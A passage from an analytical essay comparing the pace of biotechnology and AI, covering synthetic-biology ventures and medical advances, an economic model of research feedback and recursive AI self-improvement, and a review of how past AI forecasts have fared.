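Collins also suggested in 2000 that another 15 or 20 years might bring a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine". *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* points out that this has not happened and argues that the whole approach rests on unsound assumptions. That criticism goes too far for rare diseases and some cancers, but it fits most common illnesses. Collins's defence was that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones, which may be right, but the timescale of 15 or 20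 years was his own.

### Algae, yeast and the price of oil

Synthetic biologists had an early ambition to make fuel. In 2009 Exxon announced a $600 million programme to make it from algae (Scientific American, *ExxonMobil Bets $600 Million on Algae*). Up to half the money was for a company founded by Craig Venter, who had led the private effort to sequence the human genome. Exxon restructured the research in 2013, after spending more than $100 million without reaching a commercial product (Alic 2013, *Exxon’s $100 million algae biofuel investment comes up short*).

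In 2017 the partners announced a breakthrough, an alga that made twice as much oil. Exxon set a target of 10,000 barrels a day by 2025, about 0.3% of the 3.7 million barrels a day that Gas Outlook says the company produced in 2022. Exxon cut its funding at the end of 2022, and the forecast counts as missed.

The biology had improved a great deal. Venter's former company, now called Viridos, reported that its open ponds had produced 9.1 grams of oil per square metre per day (Viridos, 2023). If the ponds sustained that rate all year, they would yield several times as much oil as the same area of oil palms. But a square metre would still produce only about 3.6 litres a year. With crude oil at $80 a barrel, that is worth about $1.80, which would have to cover the pond, water, fertiliser, harvesting and processing. At that yield, the 2025 target would also have required about 160 square kilometres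 of ponds.

Some of Exxon's former research partners blame a lack of commitment. The Nation reports that the company spent $350 million over 12 years, less than 2% of the $24 billion it planned to spend on its whole business in 2023 alone. More money might have produced better algae, but the algae would still have had to compete with crude oil, which needs little processing before it can be sold.

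Amyris, a Californian company founded in 2003, ran into the same problem with yeast that turned sugar into farnesene, an oil that refiners can convert into diesel. In 2011 Amyris told investors to expect at least 40 million litres the following year, but withdrew the forecast in early 2012 because its factories were producing far less than planned. By 2015 it had cut the cost to about $1.75 a litre, still roughly four times the wholesale price of diesel. It did better with squalane, a skin-cream ingredient that manufacturers once extracted from shark livers. But it then spent heavily on its own cosmetics brands and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

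Moving production from a flask to a factory is difficult even when the price is favourable. Large tanks are harder to cool and to supply evenly with oxygen. The cells also evolve during the 28 or so doublings it takes to fill a 200,000-litre tank from a one-millilitre sample. A mutant that stops making the product can put its energy into growth. If it divides 20% faster than the cells that still make it, its numbers relative to theirs will rise nearly fiftyfold by the time the tank is full.

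Zymergen failed for a different reason. It used robots and machine learning to search for new materials. In April 2021 it raised about $500 million on the stock market, largely on the promise of Hyaline, a clear film for folding phones. Four months later it admitted that customers were having trouble using the film and that it expected no product sales that year. Its shares fell by about three-quarters in a day. The company had launched the film with a conventionally made ingredient because its microbes were not ready, so faster strain engineering would not have solved the customers' problem.

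Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots later tested GPT-5's protein recipes, designed cells for other companies in return for fees and a share of later sales. In 2021 it told investors that its laboratory output had roughly tripled each year while the cost of each operation halved, faster progress than Moore's law. Its market value that year was about $15 billion. But few of its customers' products reached the market, and Covid testing brought in most of its revenue in 2022. By late 2024 its shares had lost more than 95% of their value. Ginkgo made experiments much cheaper, but its customers still had to find products that people would buy.

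### A malaria drug and an overdose treatment

Semi-synthetic artemisinin was a technical success but could not compete with artemisinin from plants. In 2006 Jay Keasling's group at Berkeley engineered yeast to make artemisinic acid, which chemists can turn into artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria drugs. The drug company Sanofi began large-scale production in 2013 and sold the product without profit, at about $350 to $400 a kilogram. Farmers who grew sweet wormwood, the natural source, were soon selling artemisinin for less than $250. Sanofi made none in 2015 and then sold the factory.

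Thebaine, which is used to make the overdose treatment Narcan, has a more promising future. Yeast first made it in 2015, at about six millionths of a gram per litre. The Stanford review reports that by early 2024 the company Antheia was brewing it in 116,000-litre batches, each containing a tonne of thebaine, enough for roughly 100 million doses. The amount per litre had increased more than a millionfold in under nine years. Few products of engineered cells have improved so quickly, and thebaine also sells for far more than fuel.

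### Treatments that reached patients

Most of the clear successes are in medicine, which tolerates high prices better than any other market. The table dates each one from the first convincing demonstration of its method.

| Advance | First demonstration | Reached people | Gap | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic artemisinin | 2006 | 2014, first shipments to Africa | 8 years | At least 1.7 million treatments |
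| mRNA vaccines | 1990, in mice | 2020, emergency approval | 30 years | More than a billion |
| Casgevy | 2012, CRISPR editing tool | 2023, approval | 11 years | A few dozen outside trials by autumn 2025 |
| Personalised base editing | 2016, in cells | 2025, one-off treatment | 9 years | One infant |
| Pig organs | 2003, pigs without a key trigger of rejection | 2022, one-off transplant | 19 years | Fewer than 20 living patients by the end of 2025 |
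| Synthetic yeast chromosomes | 2014, first complete chromosome | Not meant for patients | – | None |

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system. Researchers first got mouse muscle to produce proteins from mRNA in 1990. It took decades to stop the RNA from causing inflammation and to find fatty particles that could carry it into cells. Researchers could then target a new virus by changing the RNA sequence, and factories could make the same vaccine for everyone.

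Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for two inherited blood disorders, is difficult to deliver. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells and edit them to produce the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth. They then destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. In the main sickle-cell trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. However, each patient needs months of preparation and weeks in hospital, and the American list price is $2.2 million.

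The infant KJ Muldoon had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. To correct his mutation, a team in Philadelphia used base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. They designed, tested and made the treatment in six months. KJ could then eat more protein and take less medicine, though doctors will have to monitor him for many years. This is the closest gene editing has come to ordinary engineering, because the team could keep most of the treatment for another patient and change the part that finds the mutation. At present that works mainly in the liver, where the particles that carry the editor naturally collect.

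Pig organs are at an earlier stage. David Bennett, the first living person to receive a heart from a gene-edited pig, survived for two months in 2022. Tim Andrews kept a pig kidney for 271 days, a record at the time, before surgeons removed it in October 2025. American regulators have cleared two companies to run formal trials. If those go well, farms could eventually supply organs to people who would otherwise die on a waiting list, but no recipient has yet lived with a pig organ long enough to show that it is a lasting replacement.

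The yeast project has produced more knowledge than products. An international group finished the last of 16 redesigned chromosomes in early 2025, about 12 million DNA letters in all, but had yet to combine them in one cell. Venter's team had built a bacterial genome of 1.1 million letters in 2010. Judging by these two projects, the largest genome people can write has doubled only about every four years. The human genome is about 250 times as long as the yeast genome.

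### Which parts are speeding up

Progress has accelerated most in work that a machine can repeat many times on a small sample, such as sequencing DNA or screening strains. Even there, progress in sequencing slowed after 2015, and the price of writing DNA may have stopped falling.

The record in medicine looks more like steady progress than acceleration. Gene editing took about a third as long as mRNA to reach patients, but there is little sign yet that new treatments reach their millionth patient any sooner. The mRNA vaccines reached more than a billion people within about a year, whereas the gene-editing therapy Casgevy reached a few dozen in two years. Fuels, cheap materials and the everyday use of genetics by doctors have all taken longer than expected.

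Biotechnology sales have grown at the pace of the field's slower parts. According to the Stanford review, the economic impact of biotechnology has doubled about every seven years, or grown about 10% a year. That is faster than most industries but well below the 41% a year of Moore's law. Most of this growth came before modern AI, so it would probably continue if AI stalled.

McKinsey's *The Bio Revolution*, published in 2020, counted about 400 possible uses of biology and estimated that they could be worth up to $4 trillion a year between 2030 and 2040. That upper figure is roughly what the world economy now adds in an ordinary year. Materials and energy account for only $0.2 to $0.3 trillion in McKinsey's breakdown of the main applications. McKinsey also thought that biology could eventually supply up to 60% of the economy's physical inputs, but about a third of those, such as timber and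 livestock, are already biological, and it described the full potential as "a long way off".

The price of DNA tests is on course to match Pearce's forecast for 2029, but his forecast that every health-conscious person would use them is not on course. The testing company 23andMe had signed up about 15 million customers by the time it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It went bankrupt partly because most people need such a test only once.

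The physicist Freeman Dyson made the most sweeping prediction, which Pearce quotes. In 2007 he said that the domestication of biotechnology would dominate the next fifty years at least as much as the domestication of computers had dominated the previous fifty. His forecast runs to 2057, and the results after 19 years are modest. American gardeners can buy petunias that glow in the dark and seeds for a purple tomato, both of which went on sale in 2024. Home computers were also at an early stage 19 years into Dyson's computer age, in 1976, when the first Apple computer went on sale as a bare circuit board.

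## How fast biological and AI progress can feed on itself

Biotechnology and computing have both improved for decades, largely because companies and governments kept spending more on them. But a take-off requires each advance to add enough to the research effort behind the next one to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding anything new. Economists' standard model of how research produces growth can be used to compare the effects of longer lives, more intelligent scientists and AI.

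### The growth model

In the model, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas (in effect, how productive they make people), L is the amount of research labour and θ sets the overall pace. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast; if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly repeat one another's work. The term β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could raise A by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A grows, unless L keeps growing too.

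Most of the evidence points to a β well above zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper estimates β for several fields, taking λ as 1. The estimate is 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, where research effort has had to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. For chips it is only 0.2, and for corn yields it is 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research one counts. Corn yields depend heavily on breeding, which is the closest thing in the data to a programme of genetic enhancement.

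Suppose research labour doubles once, relative to the path it would have followed. If λ is 1, the growth rate of technology, A, immediately doubles too. But as A rises above its old path, new ideas become harder to find, and growth falls back towards its old rate. The extra growth has disappeared once A is 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) uses a round figure of 3 for β in the whole economy, which gives a gain of 26%. A β of 3.4 gives 23%.

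Growth can return to its old rate fairly quickly. Jones calculates that if growth jumps from 1% to 2% a year and β is 3, half of the increase is gone within 14 years. With the β for chips, losing half would take two centuries.

These figures are rough. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found remarkably weak statistical evidence that growth in the number of researchers drove measured productivity at all, and they think precise estimates of β for the whole economy are poorly supported.

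### Longer careers and better researchers

If medicine doubled working lives from 40 years to 80, and the same number of people entered research each year, the research workforce would eventually double. This would take 40 years, because each year the workforce would gain only the people who would otherwise have retired. Even if nobody ever retired, the workforce would grow by the same number each year. That is a shrinking percentage of the total, so growth in the model would slow down.

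The model also treats all researchers alike. An 80-year career could produce exceptional experts, but it could also leave the same people in charge of a field for decades. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that after a leading life scientist died, outsiders published more in that scientist's field.

Enhanced researchers could make a much larger difference than longer careers. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers. If a programme produced 200 million enhanced adults, and one in ten became a researcher who did the work of ten ordinary ones, they would add the equivalent of 200 million researchers to today's 10 million, multiplying research labour by 21.

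The table applies the model to this case and some smaller ones, using λ = 1, β = 3 and baseline technology growth of 1% a year. It treats each change as immediate, which overstates the early gain from longer careers.

| Example | Research labour | Technology after 20 years | Technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers become 10% more productive | 1.1 times | 1.5% higher | 3% higher |
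| Careers last twice as long | 2 times | 13% higher | 26% higher |
| Poorer countries train far more scientists | 3 times | 24% higher | 44% higher |
| The enhanced generation described above | 21 times | 2.2 times as high | 2.8 times as high |

The gain in the last row equals about a century of growth at 1% a year. It would change human life greatly and could well count as a singularity in the broad sense. If many of the new researchers duplicated one another's work, so that λ was 0.5, the long-run gain would be only 66%. Either way, growth would return to its old rate unless another generation did better still.

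Jones asks whether better researchers could substitute for more researchers indefinitely. Education has not made this possible. Americans spent far longer in school over the twentieth century, which made them more productive, but lifespan limits how long anyone can study. For education to produce lasting growth, children whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much per hour of lessons, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

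Genetic enhancement might escape this limit for a while, but only with very large gains in each generation. If research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, and the number of researchers stays the same, each 25-year generation must be nearly four times as productive as the one before. If productivity only doubled each generation, technology would grow by about 0.9% a year with β at 3, slightly less than the 1% a year that Jones attributes to new ideas in the United States since the 1950s. For growth to accelerate, the factor of improvement would have to rise with each generation.

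Biology might still matter a great deal by preventing a slowdown. American research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but only 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Jones also shows that if the population shrinks and the number of researchers falls with it, technology approaches a ceiling. Longer careers would postpone the fall in researcher numbers, and increasing researchers' ability could offset part of it.

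### When researchers can be copied

In all these cases, people decide how many researchers there are, and better technology does not automatically supply more. AI could change that if it could do all AI research. More efficient software would then let the same chips run more AI systems, which would improve the software again. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the simplest model of self-improving AI.

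In the equation, L now depends on A. If L grows in proportion to A^s, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λs−β). There are three possible results:

- If λs is smaller than β, growth slows as technology advances.
- If they are equal, growth continues at a steady percentage.
- If λs is larger than β, every advance makes growth faster.

When a 1% gain in efficiency allows 1% more AI researchers, s is 1 and progress accelerates if λ/β > 1. The β of about 3 for the whole economy would rule out acceleration, but the β of 0.2 for chips would easily allow it. Evidence on software falls between the two. In computer chess, the field with the best data, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ/β at 0.825, which is below the threshold, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include 1.

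Copies also help less when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A thousand AI researchers can test a thousand independent ideas at once, but they have to run a chain of dependent experiments one after another. The model represents this as a lower λ.

A company whose AI models bring in more revenue can also buy more chips and run more copies, even if its software stays the same. According to Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of this kind, fully automating production would reliably raise growth a great deal because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined the two effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and found that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh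 diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

In such a simulation, a singularity means that the equations reach infinite values, which is impossible in a real economy. The six years also begin only once software research is fully automated. The result is more useful as evidence that modest automation in other areas can lead to a singularity than as a forecast of when one would happen.

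Enhanced people could in principle finance their own expansion too. If each enhanced adult paid for ten enhanced children, their number would rise tenfold every 25 years, doubling about every seven and a half. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson and co-authors, notes that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is about 13 times as fast as the enhanced population would double. Tenfold growth per generation would still be extraordinary for humans. With β at 3, the level of technology would grow by about 3% a year, three times the rate in the table, but the rate would stay constant.

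### Twenty years against a few months

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) assigns AI a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which must exceed 1 for improvements to amplify one another, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Even a strong loop can be slow, however, and how soon anybody notices its effects depends on the length of each development cycle. AI companies release new models every few months, whereas enhanced children need about 20 years to grow up. If a new AI model arrived every six months and each made research 1% more productive than the last, the total gain after 25 years would be 64%. A new human generation would have to achieve the same gain in one step, and its designers would learn only at the end whether they had succeeded.

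Iterated embryo selection does not remove this delay, because it only speeds up the breeding of embryos, and embryos do no research.

The whole route would take about 40 to 50 years, or until roughly 2066 to 2076 if a serious programme began now. That includes 15 to 30 years of development, 20 of childhood and a few more for the first enhanced researchers to achieve something. The 50-year figure includes no time for the research itself, because 30 years of development and 20 of childhood already add up to 50.

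The estimate of 15 to 30 years depends on the missing methods advancing together and on regulators accepting them without seeing how the first children turn out. If a government insisted on following a pilot group to the age of 20 before expanding the programme, the total would rise to 60 or 70 years, and more money could shorten only the laboratory work.

Allowing 20 years for growing up is also optimistic. Americans typically finish a doctorate at about 31. Unusually able children might be ready sooner, as some prodigies have been, but probably by a few years at most. A programme that aims for mature researchers rather than promising students should allow closer to 30 years.

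Cost is a smaller obstacle than time, although the estimate of $1 trillion for ten million births a year leaves out a lot. It allows $100,000 per child, which does not cover making and testing thousands of embryos for each birth, a process automation would have to make very cheap. It also excludes the cost of raising each child to 17, about $300,000 for a middle-income American family, which would bring the total to around $4 trillion.

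Pearce's proposal to edit adults would avoid most of these delays. If a round of editing took five years, including the time to find out whether it worked, research ability would have to rise by about 31% per round to keep technology growing at its present pace with the same number of researchers. That is a smaller gain than the fourfold increase needed per generation, and researchers could abandon a failed method much sooner.

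Adult enhancement would be the better biological candidate for a feedback loop if it worked, but nobody has yet raised a healthy adult's intelligence by editing genes. Five years may also be too short to measure the result, because the benefit that matters is better research, which can take a decade to recognise. Test scores could be measured sooner, but they can also rise through practice.

### How strong the AI loop is in 2026

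AI already helps build better AI, and this help has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that can write and edit entire files. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures rely on ratings by Claude models, and people still supervise the work. Even with this growth, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress.

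The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of paid-for AI also rose, from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Over 250 working days, $600 a day would be $150,000 a year. This is good evidence that researchers find AI useful, but it measures an input to research, not how much more research gets done.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The faster doubling does not prove that AI is speeding up its own development, since companies also bought far more chips in those years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues more generally that progress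 can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before any acceleration is visible.

The most direct attempt to measure the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. (The training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 700.) They then ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if companies added no more staff or chips. It would if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

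1. the return to research, which is λ/β in the growth model
2. the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
3. the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third number, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

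The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would be about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

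That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Their survey of the evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The next table repeats the calculation with those figures, keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
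| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the 9% implied by Anthropic's staff would already exceed the threshold, while the 4% implied by a doubling would not. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, its return is lower and the threshold higher. The evidence only moderately favours the view that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

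Two of the economists made a similar judgement in a note for METR (2026). They describe several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they find none of them overwhelming and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Experiments suggest why AI can be very useful to researchers without yet driving the field. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the full gain would take about three years of full-time work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve the optimised program further but made only small contributions.

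The contest was a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot saves a lot of labour in a fresh orchard but little in one that people have already picked. A company that starts using such agents could therefore make rapid progress for a short time, then slow down until a better model can find harder improvements.

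### What slows AI down

AI researchers would have to wait for experiments, much as biologists do. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10% on the final training of its models. A million extra AI researchers would produce many more ideas but would have no extra chips to test them on. Economists have tried to estimate the extent to which extra labour can make up for fewer experiments, without a clear result.

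Uneven ability also limits how far AI progress can feed on itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would still take half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limited gains, or "growth spurts", because AI is better at work whose results it can check quickly.

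Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs. If companies stopped adding chips, these gains would eventually run out. Adding chips requires electricity, capital and public consent. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Because of these limits, software and mathematics could take off while other fields change slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI might surpass people at AI research long before it could deliver the medical advances Amodei expects.

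The same limits are much less help to biology in a race to superhuman intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops outside algorithm research might take 5 to 20 years instead of a few months. Even 20 years is only about long enough for one enhanced generation to grow up, before it has done any research.

AI can also keep improving without a self-sustaining loop, as long as investors pay for more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it nearly 400 times in five years. For biology to catch up, that expansion would have to end early, and the models that existed by then would have to be too weak to carry on AI research by themselves. Both conditions would have to hold for about 40 years.

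## How forecasts of AI have fared

Many of the people who follow AI most closely expect its progress to speed up rather than stall. Their forecasting record is mixed. AI has passed many tests years before experts expected, but all the forecasts of a superhuman machine that have come due were too early.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five claims, the oldest of which comes from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name. The conference's organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, but no such machine existed by 1985.

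In 1993, Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He mentioned a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. To fix his own deadline, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year forecast counts as missed because no superhuman intelligence existed by 2023, but the period he gave has not yet ended.

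Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most experts believed, progress in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. Individual processors did stop getting much faster at about that time, but manufacturers put more of them on each chip and total computing power kept growing. The true technological unemployment he expected as the singularity approached has not appeared either.

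Kurzweil has long given 2029 as the date for human-level AI. In 2002 he agreed to a clear test of this forecast in a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Three judges will interview a machine and three people by text for two hours each, and the machine must persuade at least two judges that it is human. This forecast is not yet due either.

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to mark 172 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the world of 2009. Nine volunteers rated them true or weakly true in 42% of their judgements, and false or weakly false in 46%. A second group was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

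The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that assessors rated 24% of them true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether someone was in the room.

One reader of Armstrong's review remarked in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better. For example, he had foreseen the wide use of neural networks, as well as speech recognition and translation that worked in everyday life. This is only an informal impression, but it matters because Kurzweil's forecasts for ageing depend on biology changing as quickly as software.

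### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

Four of the questions concerned AI, and progress beat expectations on all four. Three were about how language models would perform on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The fourth was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of that at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Across the four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability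 of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four mistakes. But the forecasters overestimated progress in heavy equipment, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as machines actually removed.

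The Institute's later panel, LEAP, also underestimated AI progress. Its median forecast was that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, would be 14% by the end of 2026. The Institute has since recorded a score of 33%, and Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. Both scores exceed the forecast, but they are very unlikely to cover the same set of problems. The test's organisers keep adding problems and sort them by difficulty, so scores are comparable only when they cover the same set.

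The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow.

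A second claim followed on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed technical checks within a week and that the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not yet accepted it. According to *AI #196*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later cut it to 76,000. If either solution stands, the researchers' median forecast was almost three decades too late.

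People who expected rapid progress did better on most tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI research problems (RE-Bench; expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 81% |
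| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the latest rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for SWE-bench were too optimistic, but the test may be partly to blame. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Those faulty problems make up about a sixth of the test, so a low score can understate a model's ability.

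### AI 2027 against events

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026, which in hindsight resembled a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". In the new scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and AI research during that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

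*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a change expected after a year would take about 18 months. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best SWE-bench score, predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, rose only to 74.5%. AI Futures Project also estimates that AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because it now thinks its estimate of the initial speedup was too high.

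The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean across individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power. The team preferred to average across categories, which gives a lower figure. It also thought most of its descriptive predictions were on pace, though it admitted that some were easy. One of these, about how companies train models to follow a written set of rules, was already true when the scenario came out.

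The team later raised its estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace, and Todd gives a range of 70–90% from its August update. Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was then earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, another bold forecast, has a similar record. It argued that AI could match human experts by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the series' eight main predictions on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind.

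### Where events have lagged

Forecasters have more often been too early about what AI would do outside the laboratory. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now matches or beats them at some kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still struggling to recruit radiologists in 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

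In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026 Anthropic, which is among the heaviest users of AI, said Claude wrote just over 80% of its code. Todd thinks company leaders have generally been only a little too optimistic, since changes they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits that pattern quite well.

Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, although most forecasters did not expect them by now. Their absence is therefore evidence against the boldest economic forecasts, but not the typical one.

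On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028, despite a year of rapid progress. To meet the question's conditions, one system must score well in school mathematics and a language test, master an old video game and pass a version of the Turing test used for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. Forecasters may be allowing for the time before anyone bothers to run this unusual set of tests on one system.

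| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simon (1965): machines can do any human work | 1985 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a computer beats the best chess player | About 1998 | Met in 1997 |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Missed |
| Hinton (2016): AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2026 | Partly met |
| Musk (2019): a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| Amodei (2025): AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
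| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| *AI 2027*: leading company earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | Met |
| Anthropic (2025): "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | Early 2028 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

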